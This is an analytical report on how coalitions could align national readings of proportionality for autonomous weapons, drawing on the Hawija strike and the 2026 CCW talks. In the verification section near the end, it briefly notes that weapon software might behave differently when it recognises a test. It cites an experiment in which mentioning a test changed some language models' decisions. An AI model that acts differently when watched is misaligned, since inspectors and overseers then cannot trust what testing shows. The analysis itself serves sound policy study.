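In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, some governments had a stronger veto. NATO had 19 members, and the Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* notes that keeping them united was politically important. France blocked or delayed attacks on several targets, including bridges in Belgrade, and Britain claimed a say over targets for American bombers flying from British bases. French objections also reportedly delayed the bombing of Serbia's state television headquarters, which killed 16 people when it went ahead in April.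 The United States planned its stealth aircraft and cruise missile strikes separately, so the allies could not veto everything. Many of the objections were at least partly political, which makes them poor evidence of how each state read the law.

### The Dutch strike on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s from a US-led coalition bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq. The Dutch government's inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), reconstructed how the coalition chose and approved the target.

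American analysts had located the factory in December 2014. It stood in an industrial area with homes on several sides, and the CIA warned of possible harm to the "adjacent residential neighbourhood". Over the next five months, intelligence staff examined 13 sets of images and saw activity at the site in only three.

The first plan used five 500-pound bombs, with an estimated risk of civilian casualties. Because the United States and the Netherlands both had a casualty cut-off value of zero, planners changed the weapons to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound bombs. The new estimate was one civilian casualty, a guard, by day and none at night.

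Like other American estimates, this one left out secondary explosions because nobody can consistently predict them. The commander had to use judgement to allow for them. The coalition and the Dutch both knew the site held explosives, but not how much. The coalition later calculated that it had held more than 18,000 kilograms.

The Dutch had little chance to check the American work. They had two red card holders, both pilots, at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, but no intelligence specialist there, and their legal adviser was in Jordan. They could also see only part of the intelligence, because the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) restricted access to it. Denmark had sent both a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. When the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer found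 the information too weak.

The Dutch officers did add one precaution. They asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets.

The bombs set off the stored explosives. An American investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), recorded 136 destroyed buildings and 127 severely damaged ones. The Dutch inquiry concluded that at least 70 civilians died. *Committee Sorgdrager*, published by PAX, a Dutch peace organization that did its own research in the town, gives a figure of 85 or more.

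The inquiry's main finding was that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives. It also found that the Dutch had relied entirely on American intelligence and had taken a risk by sending too few experts to Qatar. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) restated its view that Dutch and American forces should have known that people lived in the industrial area, including many who had fled there. It held that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk.

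The inquiry left the courts to decide whether the strike was lawful. The American investigation had found that it was. The Dutch government apologized in its Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025) but maintained that the attack was lawful. The ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) repeats that position.

Conflicting national readings did not cause these deaths, because both states applied a limit of zero. The Intercept (2022) reports that the chief of targets at US Central Command defended the estimate as correctly done. An autonomous weapon with the same data and a limit of zero would have attacked too, because the expected harm was zero. Even the strictest limit may not prevent civilian deaths if the data that allies share are wrong.

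### What happens to a veto when software decides

A red card holder needs details of a proposed strike and time to examine them. A coalition working group considered the Hawija target on 28 May, five days before the attack, and allies could state their restrictions there. For close air support, the target was unknown when the aircraft took off, so the Dutch officer judged each request over the radio. The pilot could still divert a strike at the last moment, as in October 2014, when a Dutch pilot steered a laser-guided bomb onto waste ground because two unidentified vehicles had appeared.

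The lighter bombs at Hawija used satellite guidance, and nobody could redirect them after release. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the defence minister wrongly told parliament the pilot could have aborted the attack.

An autonomous weapon's target may be unknown at launch, and there may be no radio contact afterwards. In that case, a national officer can veto only the launch, after examining the search area, the duration, the target profiles and the limit on harm. This is a real power, but the officer has to judge a range of possible strikes instead of a strike on one building.

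Even when people stay involved, faster targeting leaves them less time to decide. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that armed forces must delegate more authority if they want to target quickly and on a large scale, and must balance speed with legal safeguards.

A Dutch reform since Hawija would help here. The red card could only stop an attack, whereas the Netherlands now wants a national authority, with a lawyer and an intelligence officer on its team, to approve each use of force. The difference matters most when communications fail, because a weapon that needs approval would then hold fire, while one that doesn't could still strike.

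Other methods vary in how well they carry over to autonomous weapons. A caveat that keeps a state's forces out of a province is easy to turn into a boundary on a map, but one that forbids attacks on objects that help the enemy only by earning money requires information the weapon's sensors cannot collect.

Shared target lists are harder to fix. The coalition's list described the Hawija factory as having a purely military use and gave the legal concerns as "none identified at this time", without the reasoning for either conclusion. If an American analyst marks a refinery as a military objective because it funds the enemy, an ally's software that copies the entry also copies the American reading of the law.

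### One ally's sensor and another's weapon

Suppose an American surveillance drone finds three oil tankers, labels them "military objective" and sends their positions and the label to a British weapon. The weapon's software recognizes tankers but relies on the label for their legal status. The weapon attacks them, although a British lawyer would probably have kept tankers off the target list.

If the British drone finds the tankers and the American weapon destroys them, each machine follows its own state's settings. But British information has enabled an attack that Britain itself would probably not carry out.

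A label can also omit how confident the system was when it assigned it. The American system might label an object a rocket launcher at 70 per cent confidence, while the British weapon requires 90 per cent. If the message contains only the word "launcher", the British weapon cannot apply its threshold.

Passing on the percentage solves only part of the problem. In the earlier example of launchers in a town, a second independent flag raised the weapon's confidence from 16 to 78 per cent. If two allies' systems analyse the same video and a weapon treats their flags as independent, its confidence rises by the same amount with no new evidence. To prevent this, each message would have to identify the video its flag came from.

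### An exported weapon with the supplier's defaults

Australia might buy an American drone whose harm model gives wounded soldiers and military medical staff a weight of zero, because the US manual generally leaves them out of the proportionality assessment. An Australian commander cuts the casualty limit from 15 to 5 and believes the drone is now more cautious. It then finds a launcher beside a field hospital, where a strike would kill eight patients and medics. The model counts none of them, so the drone attacks. Australia's manual probably protects these people, but the commander had no setting that would make the drone count them.

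The buyer's legal reviewers should catch such a default, but they would need to see how the harm model works, which the supplier may regard as secret. They would also need to know about every update, because a new version could change the reading of proportionality without changing any value on the commander's screen.

Buyers already depend on suppliers to configure weapons. When the Netherlands received its lighter bombs in 2015, staff from Boeing, the American manufacturer, travelled to the air base in Jordan to set up the software on the Dutch F-16s. Nothing suggests that they changed how the Dutch applied the law. But a state that cannot configure its own weapon will find it hard to check whose reading of proportionality the weapon follows.

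Some suppliers, including the makers of the SPICE-250 bomb, leave such choices to the customer, but the customer still has to recognize them as legal decisions.

### A mixed swarm

In a swarm, software divides tasks among the drones. Suppose American, British and Australian drones fly together, each with its own state's settings. If a British drone's settings rule out attacking a target, the software gives the task to an American drone whose settings allow it. Each state's caveats have worked as intended for its own drones, but the swarm as a whole follows the most permissive reading at every target.

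The way a swarm combines three states' refusals can greatly change how often it attacks. In a simple example, each state would refuse 40 per cent of targets, independently of the others. If the swarm held fire only when all three refused, it would spare 6.4 per cent of targets (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and attack the rest. If one refusal were enough, it would spare 78.4 per cent. Real refusals would overlap a great deal, because all three states would spare targets such as an obvious school, so the gap would be smaller.

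Human coalitions also reassign missions, as the American strikes over Kosovo show. But a human commander who hears that an ally has refused a target may ask why and learn that the ally has seen children nearby. Software that treats a refusal as a lack of available drones misses that warning. The British drones might also refuse to carry out the attack but still guide it or jam the defences.

### Who is legally responsible

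A state is responsible for its own attacks even if an ally chose the target. It may also be responsible for helping with someone else's attack. According to Wentker (2022), joint operations, including those against Islamic State, often raise the question of what obligations states have concerning their partners' conduct.

The main rule is Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The International Court of Justice treats this rule as customary law. A state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful for it to commit. Lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must also intend to help with the violation.

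If only the assisting state has joined a treaty, the other state's conduct may not be wrongful, and Article 16 then does not apply. But both states must obey the customary rule of proportionality. If they interpret it differently, a court could decide that one of them is wrong, and an ally that knowingly supplied the coordinates could share responsibility. An automatic data link makes knowledge harder to establish for a single strike, but it is easier to establish if a state read the weapon's target list before connecting its sensors to the weapon.

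Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions also requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for them. The ICRC reads this as a duty not to assist violations and to do what is reasonably possible to prevent them, including those by allies. The United States rejects a general legal duty to make other states comply. It is less clear how far the British and Israeli governments think the duty extends to others' conduct.

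In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 arms export licences because of a clear risk that Israel might use the items in serious violations of IHL in Gaza. It exempted parts for the international pool that supplies F-35 fighter jets, since a suspension could have disrupted the whole programme. The High Court dismissed a challenge to that exemption in June 2025. A supplier of shared weapons software might likewise be unable to cut off one user without affecting the rest.

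European states also risk liability under the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind the United States, Israel or Australia. How far the Convention applies in wartime is contested. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the victims had not been within the NATO states' jurisdiction. In 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks across Ukraine, partly because Russia was trying to take control of territory there. It is uncertain how that reasoning would apply to a coalition that bombs from the air without trying to take territory.

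The duty to investigate deaths is a more immediate risk. In the Jaloud case in 2014, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Netherlands had not properly investigated a fatal shooting at a checkpoint in Iraq. In 2021 it accepted that Germany had to investigate its air strike on two fuel tankers in Afghanistan, but found that its investigation had been adequate.

Investigators of an autonomous strike would need the weapon's records, which an ally or a manufacturer might hold. A state can also lose track of its own records. The Dutch defence ministry told the Hawija inquiry that it had overwritten video from the morning after the attack, then found the video at an air base two months after the inquiry published its report. *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), the ministry's investigation of another strike, recommends agreements that would require allies to tell the Netherlands at once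 about suspected civilian casualties from Dutch attacks.

### Adopting the strictest setting

The simplest remedy is for every weapon to follow the most cautious member's rules. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposes a "dependency cap", modelled on NATO's caveats, which would limit the weapons' autonomy to the highest level that every member has approved. The coalition would recalculate the cap whenever a state joined, left or changed its rules.

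The cost is that one small contributor could restrict everyone. The United States might then leave cautious allies out or run its own operation alongside theirs, as it partly did over Kosovo. It is also unclear what "strictest" means when one state counts more kinds of harm and another accepts less of it. In the earlier substation example, one way of counting gave two deaths and another gave 14:

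| Rule | Deaths counted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 14 | 20 | Strikes |
| State B | 2 | 5 | Strikes |
| Strictest value for each setting | 14 | 5 | Holds fire |

Both states would attack, but combining their strictest values forbids it. The coalition would be following a rule that neither state holds.

The coalition could instead run each state's complete rule separately and attack only if every rule allows it. Blycha and colleagues propose something similar, in which an AI system may use force only if separate checks run for each designated officer all allow it. In the example, the coalition would attack. This approach respects what each state believes, and one refusal protects the target, so it would also solve the swarm's problem. But every drone would need all the members' rules, or a reliable link to a machine that has them. The approach also could not have prevented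 Hawija, because both states' checks would have started from the same estimate.

### National configuration files

States could instead load their own settings into a common weapon. Geopolitical Monitor suggests national profiles that a coalition can swap without rebuilding the software. In *Boundary Crossing*, a scenario invented by a software developer, drones from different countries each follow their own signed file of rules, including new rules that arrived 47 seconds earlier.

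This remedy suits exported weapons best, but a file can change only what the designers made adjustable, which may not include the harm model. Each file also needs a legal review, and 47 seconds is too short for one unless lawyers have already approved the range of permitted values. In a mixed swarm, separate files alone produce the permissive result described above.

Allies would also have to know roughly what is in one another's files. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is moving towards shared control software for its navies' uncrewed systems. Global Security Review's *Allied autonomy is creating a new seam in extended deterrence* argues that AUKUS still lacks a clear statement of each ally's rules for using force, and proposes that allies publish national profiles. Neither AUKUS nor NATO appears to have published any, and states have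 a good reason to hesitate, since an enemy could plan around a published limit. Sharing the files in confidence would reduce that risk but leave out allies without the necessary clearance.

### Labelling target data

Allies that share sensors and target lists could attach to each entry the reasons for listing it. A useful label for a refinery would state whether the enemy uses its fuel or only its revenue, how confident the analyst is, which images support the claim, and which kinds of harm the estimate covers. A British weapon could then reject a refinery listed only for its revenue, and a Dutch planner would see that the estimate for a bomb factory leaves out secondary explosions.

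Labels should include an expiry date. In March 2016 a Dutch aircraft bombed a building in Mosul using an American damage estimate that was seven weeks old, which the coalition's rules allowed. According to Just Security, the Islamic State members had apparently left by then, and two families were moving out. Nobody in the building survived. A weapon that rejected estimates older than a day would have held fire, though shorter limits require more surveillance flights and leave fewer usable targets.

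The largest drawback of a detailed label is that it could reveal intelligence sources. The Five Eyes states withheld intelligence from the Dutch partly to protect theirs. A label is also limited by the information behind it. At Hawija it could have included a warning that the estimate ignored stored explosives, but it could not have shown that there were 18,000 kilograms of them. Someone would still have had to read the warning and decide whether to attack, and the Dutch had no intelligence specialist in Qatar for that.

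## Arms control when states disagree about the underlying rule

Allies can compare the settings of their autonomous weapons in confidence, but rivals have little reason to do so, and any outside limit on an enemy's weapons has to come from law that both sides accept. Governments mainly discuss such limits in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text, and the easiest wording to agree on is one that lets every state keep its own reading of proportionality.

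### The elements of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that the group reached consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference, held the following week, at which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the result. The elements, which are not binding, describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that IHL applies to it, require control and human judgement, and cover risk reduction and accountability.

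An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), allows states to use autonomous weapons only in ways that comply with IHL, and names proportionality as one of the rules that apply. Every government can accept this wording because it does not settle any of the disputed terms. In the earlier substation example, one weapon strikes and the other holds fire, yet both governments could report that they had complied.

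A stricter-looking clause in the same draft has the same weakness. It prohibits the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A state that does not count deaths several weeks after a power cut could argue that IHL does not require it to anticipate them.

Turkey, which is not a party to AP I, recorded its own reading a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "must" in the text applies to each state only "to the extent of that state's own obligations". Turkey also denied that its consent made these clauses customary law, or that the references to control created any standard beyond existing IHL. The statement works much like the declarations that states made on joining AP I, but the text it qualifies is not legally binding.

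The chair had already edited the text to make such agreement possible. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September he presented a draft in which he had reworded several paragraphs to allow for "varying national obligations" and deleted one on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The US delegate observed that states hold different legal views and belong to different treaties. Austria later warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine IHL.

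States reached the same kind of accommodation over the wording on human control. In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In its statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegates instead referred to "control and human judgment". Turkey understood this not to require constant, direct human control, while France took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

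### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Jurist reports that it gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an international instrument. States put off deciding whether this will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group is to make a recommendation. The mandate therefore goes beyond general discussion but does not authorize treaty negotiations.

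About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time to work out how IHL applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. Russia argued that existing law covers them and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

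The larger European powers took intermediate positions before the conference. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the September elements and could "command broad support", but did not call for a binding treaty. France said the mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and offered to work on a version everyone could accept. Germany considered the draft elements "a very solid basis" and preferred a broad description of the weapons to a narrow one, according to another transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

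Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, according to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The group's own heading, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, makes the support sound slightly firmer. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks.

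The group now has two years to decide what the instrument should contain. The instrument could restate IHL, set limits that don't require weighing harm against advantage, have states disclose how they read the law, or combine these approaches.

### Restating the existing law

Russia and the United States have argued that existing law suffices, ThePrint reports, and there is a serious case for this view. Proportionality applies to every attack, whatever the weapon, and a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. The disputes about human shields and power cuts are older than autonomous weapons and affect piloted aircraft just as much. A treaty that settled them only for autonomous drones could leave a state with one rule for those drones and another for piloted jets. Russia also argues that autonomy could reduce harm, so new prohibitions might keep useful weapons off the battlefield.

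Restating the law still makes it harder for a government to blame a machine for an unlawful strike, since the December draft places legal obligations on states and people and "not on machines". A binding restatement would also give states outside Additional Protocol I a treaty duty of proportionality for these weapons, where they now rely mainly on customary law.

The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 repeats AP I's proportionality test almost word for word, and it binds the United States, Israel, India and Turkey, none of which has joined AP I. But it does not specify which deaths count or define "excessive", so states could keep their own readings. Its technical requirements did more to change the weapons. For example, anti-personnel mines must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron would.

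Critics object that a restatement would not require any state to change a setting. At the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Sierra Leone called for specific prohibitions "beyond merely restating existing rules". The ICRC likewise wants the text to clarify how the rules apply and add measures for problems particular to autonomous weapons.

The argument that existing law suffices is convincing for plainly unlawful attacks, such as a strike that kills a crowd to destroy one lorry, but weaker where states disagree about what the law requires. Even the United States wants "further elaboration" of how existing rules apply, which suggests that the rules alone give designers too little guidance.

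### Limits that need no weighing

A treaty can avoid some disputes about proportionality by keeping weapons out of the situations that cause them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding two such limits to the elements. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the status of these targets is less likely to change before the strike.

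The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to situations with no civilians or civilian objects present. The table applies these limits to the four earlier cases, assuming every weapon is set to allow up to ten expected deaths. "Differ" means that some national readings would lead to a strike and others would not.

| Treaty rule | Tank column in the desert | Oil tankers | Substation | Launcher with human shields |
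|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with IHL | All strike | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Attack only objects military by nature | All strike | None strike | None strike | Differ |
| Operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | All strike | Differ | None strike | None strike |
| Both limits | All strike | None strike | None strike | None strike |

Together, the two limits produce the same result under every reading in these cases, but neither does so alone. A rocket launcher is military by nature even when human shields surround it, so the limit on targets does not settle how to count the shields. The ban on civilian objects does not settle the tanker case, because the United States could class the tankers as military objectives.

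The ban on weapons aimed at people would not affect any of the four cases, because all the targets are objects. It would settle a separate dispute over whether a weapon may attack a member of an armed group who does not fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

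The objection to this ban is that it would rule out some lawful and useful attacks. A small garrison facing a night assault could not set a gun to fire automatically at soldiers crossing a fenced strip, even if no civilians lived for miles around. Soldiers could also make themselves safer from autonomous weapons by leaving their vehicles.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature also has a military disadvantage. Armed groups often fight from ordinary pick-up trucks, and an army may run its headquarters from a hotel. The limit would protect these from autonomous weapons even when they were lawful targets and nobody else was nearby. The attacker might then use artillery, which could do more damage.

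States can also read "by nature" differently. The US Army and Marine Corps handbook treats objects that contain military objectives as military by category, which could cover far more than tanks. A treaty could reduce the problem by listing equipment and defining it by physical features. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, defined a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres. But such a list needs updating and will leave out improvised weapons.

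### Why the limit on targets disappeared

According to the ICRC, drafts from May and December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft no longer included this limit. The December wording was already looser because it referred only to "military objects". AP I does not define that phrase, and a state could read it as covering anything that is a lawful target at the time.

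Neither the ICRC's paper nor the chair's account of his September edits explains the removal. Most likely, the limit was removed because it went beyond existing law. AP I also allows attacks on objects that are military by location, purpose or use. Russia opposed any additional restrictions, and the United States insisted that the text distinguish accurately between legal principles and other measures. Under the consensus rule, either state could have blocked the limit by objecting. In March, Belgium had warned delegations against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

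Human Rights Watch noted that the July draft still called for restrictions on the type of target. Without the ICRC's limit, however, each state could choose the types, so the United States could include oil tankers while another state left them out.

### Lessons from incendiary weapons and landmines

The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons shows how a fixed limit can work and how a state can weaken it. The protocol prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military objectives within a concentration of civilians. The ban applies whatever the target's value, so a pilot does not have to weigh that value against civilian deaths.

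When the United States joined the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them in populated areas if it judged that they would cause less harm than the alternatives. It reasoned that fire might safely destroy a store of biological agents that explosives would scatter. Several European states objected to the reservation because it brings back the comparison of harms that the rule was meant to avoid. The biological example is a good argument against an absolute rule, but an exception that each state judges for itself is very hard to police. A treaty on autonomous weapons could instead name narrow exceptions or bar reservations, though it would probably attract fewer members.

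The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines is stricter. It defines such a mine partly by whether it explodes from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC borrows this language in its proposed ban on weapons aimed at people. Governments negotiated the convention outside the CCW after failing to agree on a full ban within it. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

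Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a separate process for autonomous weapons, in which supporters of binding rules could adopt strict limits without a Russian or American veto. South Africa and South Korea warn that this would fragment efforts to regulate these weapons. A treaty without the main producers would do little to bring American or Israeli weapons closer to the ICRC's reading of proportionality, although it could affect what those producers sell to members.

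States can also leave a treaty with clear rules when a threat grows. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine-ban convention. Bangladesh told the CCW group that arms control is "a calculation of security" and rarely an act of goodwill. It argued for negotiating early, before technology and strategic rivalry overtook the agreement states had reached. The ICRC makes a similar case, citing the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely. Autonomous weapons are already in use against equipment, so that precedent fits weapons aimed at people better than it fits autonomous weapons as a whole.

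### Publishing readings and answers

States could also disclose their disagreements without first resolving them. In September 2026 the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their IHL obligations when using autonomous weapons, to inform an instrument and build confidence. India wanted states to use the CCW to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home. The December 2025 draft had encouraged states to share practices on weapon reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

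General descriptions of review procedures would reveal little about what a weapon does. Answers to common test cases would be more useful. States could all answer questions such as these:

- An attack on a substation will kill two technicians at once and 12 people through unsafe water within six weeks. How many deaths enter the proportionality assessment?
- A strike on a launcher will kill eight patients and medics in a military field hospital. Do their deaths count?
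- An armed group sells oil to pay its fighters but does not use the fuel. Are its tankers military objectives?

The answers would show which harms a state counts and which targets it allows, but not its casualty limit or confidence threshold. They would also fill gaps, since Britain and Israel do not appear to have published a clear position on the second question. Allies could use the answers to plan joint operations, and buyers could compare them with a supplier's default settings. States need not agree on a single reading to take part, and this design is easier to start than a ban because the United States and India support voluntary exchange.

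One objection to publication is that a state can publish one reading and program another. It can also give vague answers or none, and the states with the most permissive settings have the least reason to take part. Publication might even do harm, because if several powerful states openly excluded wounded soldiers from the count, others could cite those answers as evidence that the law allows it. However, critics and courts cannot challenge a reading they do not know about.

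Enemies could exploit some answers, for instance by surrounding their launchers with people whose deaths a state has promised to count when judging proportionality. The added risk is modest where manuals already contain the same information, but would be much greater if states published their numerical limits. Turkey has said that nothing in the September report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

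Compulsory disclosure would meet resistance, but it has precedents. The amended mines protocol requires parties to report annually, including on the steps they have taken to meet its technical requirements. The Convention on Cluster Munitions requires states that keep these weapons for training to report on them. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, writes that one participant in a January 2026 consultation complained that the autonomous weapons draft had borrowed that convention's exception for training without its reporting duties. The chair later deleted the paragraph containing the exception.

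### What inspectors could check

The CCW has no standing inspectorate, so effective verification would need new powers. Inspectors would first have to establish that a weapon falls under the treaty. A drone's wreck may not show whether an operator chose its target, because many drones could let either the operator or the software choose.

The September elements partly address this by describing weapons by what they can do. The chair recorded that neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function determines whether it fits the description. The incendiary weapons protocol, by contrast, covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or cause burns. White phosphorus shells designed to make smoke therefore generally fall outside it, even though they can burn people severely.

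The elements exclude weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that people have determined, such as a particular formation. They still cover a weapon that selects its own targets from a general class, such as all tanks in a district. Ireland pointed out that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer such a weapon flies and the further it travels. Inspectors would also need mission records to find out what the operator had chosen, since the elements could cover one drone and exclude an identical one.

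Some treaty rules would be much easier to check than others.

| Rule | What inspectors could examine | What could change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flight time | Fuel capacity, battery and timer | The hardware, or the timer if software controls it |
| Self-deactivation | A sample of weapons under test | The software or the quality of later batches |
| No attacks on people | Target profiles and trials with dummies | A new profile |
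| Only listed military equipment | Target profiles and trials with decoys | A new profile |
| No civilians in the area | Satellite images, strike sites and witnesses | The area chosen for the next mission |
| Counting a certain kind of harm | Simulated attacks | The harm model |
| Limit on expected deaths | Simulated attacks or the settings file | A single number |

Rules about hardware are the most durable. A drone with a 20-minute battery cannot patrol for two days, whatever its software allows. The rules that would do most to make national readings of proportionality more alike are near the bottom of the table, because a state can change the software after an inspection.

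Trials can establish how a weapon behaves, but only with the software tested and in conditions like those of the trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks human dummies in fewer than one per cent of encounters, inspectors would need 299 independent trials without an attack, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Even then, a weapon that recognized dummies in an open field might mistake a person on a motorcycle for a vehicle.

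Inspectors could also test how a weapon counts harm without reading its code. They could simulate repeated strikes on the same target, adding one immediate death each time. A weapon with a limit of 20 deaths would stop striking above 20. They could then repeat the test with 12 later deaths from unsafe water added to each case. A weapon that counted the later deaths would stop above 8 immediate deaths, while one that did not count them would still stop above 20.

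The difference between the two results shows which reading the weapon follows, but the test also discloses the limit, which the state would want to keep secret. A neutral laboratory could run the test and publish only whether the later deaths made a difference. The state would still have to trust the laboratory with its weapon, and software that could recognize a test might behave differently in combat. The earlier experiment with language models showed that merely mentioning a test can change how some AI systems weigh a decision.

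To detect later changes, a state could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. After a disputed strike, investigators could compare the deposited fingerprint with one in the weapon's records without seeing the software itself. But a munition usually destroys itself when it strikes, and the state that launched it would control any records at headquarters. The approved software might also let commanders change the casualty limit for each mission, and the fingerprint would then be the same whether the limit was five or 50.

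Investigating strikes afterwards avoids some of these problems. If a treaty barred autonomous weapons from areas with civilians, investigators could use witnesses and satellite images to show that people lived there. Under a proportionality rule, they would also need to know what harm and what advantage the attacker had expected, and most of that evidence would be in secret files. A fixed limit is therefore easier to enforce as well as to program, although investigators would still have to prove that the weapon was autonomous.

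The September elements left the problem of changing settings largely unresolved. Human Rights Watch had welcomed draft wording that let only a human change a weapon's target and mission parameters. After the group adopted its report, France's list of missing elements included limits on changes by the weapon itself and legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States also wants the group to work on when and how states should review modifications. A rule on such reviews could require a new one whenever a state altered its harm model, but the state's own lawyers would carry it out using their own reading of proportionality.
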